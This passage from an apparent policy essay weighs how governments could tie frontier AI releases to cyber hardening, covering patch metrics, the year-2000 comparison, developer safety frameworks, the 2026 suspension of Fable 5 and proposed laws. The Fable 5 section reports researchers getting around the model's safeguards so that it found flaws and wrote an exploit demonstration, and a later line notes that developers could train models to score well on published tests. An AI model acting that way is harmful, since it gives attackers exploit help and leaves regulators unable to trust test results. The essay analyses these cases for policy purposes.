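The 30 days also give most defenders no time with the model, because only the government has it then. If rivals' progress doesn't change, a month's delay would shorten a head start of five to seven months by a seventh to a fifth. Trusted partners get the model next, but the order sets no minimum for how long they have it before the public does.

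The same order directs agencies to harden systems, giving them 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates scans and patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But the order doesn't make a model's release depend on this work, so a developer could finish the review on time even if the clearinghouse had not yet fixed any flaws.

### What a milestone could measure

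The share of serious flaws that maintainers have repaired is an unreliable milestone because they can only count the flaws someone has found. If they have fixed 800 of 1,000 known flaws and a better model finds another 1,000, the share falls from 80% to 40%, although the software is no worse than before. A developer could also keep the share high by scanning less. The share also depends on who rates severity, since Claude rates far more flaws as serious than maintainers do. Some projects no longer have a maintainer to fix flaws.

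The time owners take to install a fix is a better measure in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how many flaws a model finds. But the average can be low even when the machines that matter most are still unpatched. If 900 of 1,000 water controllers get a fix within two days and the other 100 never do, the median is at most two days, yet an attacker still has 100 targets. A better target would limit the share of machines still unpatched after 30 days. Organisations would also need a complete record of what they own, which Equifax didn't have.

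The cost of breaking into a specific system with a current model comes closest to what people want to know. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 broke Firefox for about $1,000 but did not break Chrome with about $100,000 of attempts. A regulator could require a product to withstand $1 million of attempts.

A few failed attacks prove little, however. If a model fails in all ten independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. It takes about 60 runs without a success to bring that upper limit down to 5%. The result also goes out of date quickly. The median cost of breaking into AISI's Zero Energy range fell by more than half between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Owners may never pass a test that always uses the newest model, but passing a test that uses an old one means less each month. Testers would also have to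 attack a copy of a water plant's systems, and the copy may differ from the original.

A regulator could instead track how many new flaws each scan finds. Suppose three scans on the same budget find 100, 40 and 16 serious flaws. Each finds 40% as many as the last, so if that rate holds, all later scans together should find only about 11 more. But the decline may only mean that this model has found what it can, and another model may find more, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. The test therefore needs several different models, and it may have to start over when a new one is released.

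Simple facts about how a system is set up are more dependable. Outsiders can scan the internet and count the water controllers that respond, and the count doesn't depend on which AI model is newest. A requirement that fewer than 1% of known controllers respond would not cover flaws inside the controllers, but it would be easy to check, and utilities could meet it within months.

### The year 2000 problem

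Governments and companies repaired a huge number of computers before 1 January 2000. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so on that date a computer might read "00" as 1900 and badly miscalculate a pension or a loan. Owners knew what the flaw was and when it would cause errors. They could also test for it by setting the clock on a copy of the system to 31 December 1999, letting midnight pass and checking the results.

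The US government counted how many of its mission-critical systems were ready for the year 2000. The share rose from about a fifth in mid-1997 to 92% at the end of March 1999 and 99.9% that December. Few serious failures occurred when the date changed, although a faulty repair interrupted the processing of American spy satellite images.

Unlike the year 2000 problem, AI-driven attacks have no fixed date, and defenders don't know which flaws attackers will use. A system that passed its year 2000 test was ready, but attackers adapt, so a system that withstands today's best model may not withstand the next one. Companies can also lobby to change any date in a release policy, which they could not do with 1 January 2000.

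People still disagree about how much of the work to fix the year 2000 computer bug was necessary, because countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Supporters of a long delay in deploying AI while systems are hardened would likewise face the argument, after every year without major problems, that the precaution was unnecessary.

Governments can still use the method for smaller jobs. For example, they could require water plants to remove default passwords from every controller by 1 January 2028. That requirement targets a known flaw by a set date, and inspectors can check whether plants have met it, whereas "make water plants secure" has no clear test.

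### What developers have promised

For now, developers mostly apply their own tests, which they publish in safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High cyber capability. It also requires safeguards during development for models with Critical capability. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

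By that definition, a Critical model might stop being Critical if owners hardened their systems enough. But OpenAI doesn't have to wait for that hardening, and it didn't wait with GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a "safety case", a reasoned argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before general release of a model that reaches a set level of cyber capability. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic set its condition for Mythos-class models in the Glasswing announcements.

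These promises are useful because outsiders can hold a company to what it wrote. But the company also judges whether it has met its own criteria, and it can change them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The case of Fable 5 shows what can happen when a government disagrees with a developer about whether its safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the month before launch, the company doubled the staff working on the safeguards. The US government, the UK's AISI and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

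On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

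The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known. In its later tests, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

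Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. But if the account is accurate, the directive did little to protect anyone, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Glasswing. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to reverse the directive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

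Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

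The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attack then needs, and how easily others can obtain the technique.

The baseline for this scale shifts as publicly available tools improve. According to SecurityBrief UK, helping someone find a flaw before its disclosure could count as a large gain, but the same help counts as none once ordinary scanners can find the flaw. The same jailbreak is therefore rated less serious as open-weight models improve. This is reasonable, because blocking help that attackers can get from a downloaded model achieves little. But a safeguards condition also becomes easier to meet as dangerous capabilities spread,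 even if nobody has hardened any systems.

### Who could order a pause

The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a new law or an existing power. Ten days after the order, the government turned to an existing power, export controls.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the voluntary scheme as licensing in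 practice. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

Several proposals would replace this improvised power with a legal one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill was introduced in the House and referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

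*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the limits on this power. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the government would have struggled to justify suspending Fable 5 under these rules.

Other proposals would check models earlier. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An article in Just Security suggests licensing large training runs and letting regulators pause deployment when a model's capabilities cross "pre-defined lines". The Institute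 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal for an evaluator that could not block a release with Anthropic's proposal to let the government block one.

A legislature could turn a pre-defined line into a hardening condition, though none of these proposals is one. For example, it could restrict a model for as long as the model can break into standard copies of a power company's systems. The developer could then satisfy the rule by helping to harden those systems.

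### Duties on owners and software makers

Governments can also demand hardening without intervening in AI releases. On 22 June, the heads of six cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

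The agencies urged leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They set no level at which an organisation would be safe and told leaders to assume that breaches will occur. That fits poorly with the idea that a dangerous model can go on sale once systems are hardened to a certain level.

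The warning was only advice, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties on companies that sell software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

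The Act has two of the features that made the year 2000 work manageable, a deadline and a partial test. Its test is weaker than the year 2000 one because a product with no known flaws may have many unknown ones. A maker might even prefer not to look for them, although the Act also requires regular security testing. Most of the duties don't apply to products already on the market before December 2027. Five years of updates is also short for a pump controller that runs for twenty. Medical devices fall under separate rules.

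The Act largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software without selling it. But a company that builds their code into a product must tell them about any flaw it finds in that code. If the company has written a fix, it must share that too, which helps an overloaded maintainer more than a report alone.

### Waits that become permanent

Officials have a reason to prolong any restriction they control. The public will blame them if they approve a model and criminals use it to shut down hospitals, but few people will notice if they hold back a model that a hospital could have used to find flaws in its own systems. Companies that have already passed the review may also welcome a slow process for newcomers.

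In 2026, the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 about 12. The process outlasted both, and outsiders can't see how it works. The White House finalised its framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either.

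Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules. Smaller laboratories have also complained, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fear that Washington is quietly choosing who gets a head start in the AI race.

Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its exact tests, developers could train models to score well on them, and attackers would learn which systems it was worried about. But it could publish the time limits, the grounds for refusal and the appeals process without revealing any test questions.

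Axios also reports that the framework excludes open models. A permanent restriction would therefore apply to models whose developers can monitor users, while attackers could still download open models. War on the Rocks warns that sudden, unpredictable pauses may push customers towards Chinese models.

The best way to prevent a permanent wait is to make the wait end by default. For example, a law could hold a model back for 90 days and allow two 30-day extensions. For each extension, the authority would have to publish evidence that owners of named systems were using the time to repair them. The wait would end early if someone released an equally capable open-weight model. Such a law would sometimes allow a model's release before the repairs were finished, but owners would know how long they had.

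If such a rule had applied to Mythos Preview from 7 April, the wait would have ended on 6 July without an extension. With two extensions, it could have lasted until 4 September, but the release of GLM-5.3's weights would probably have ended it about a week earlier.
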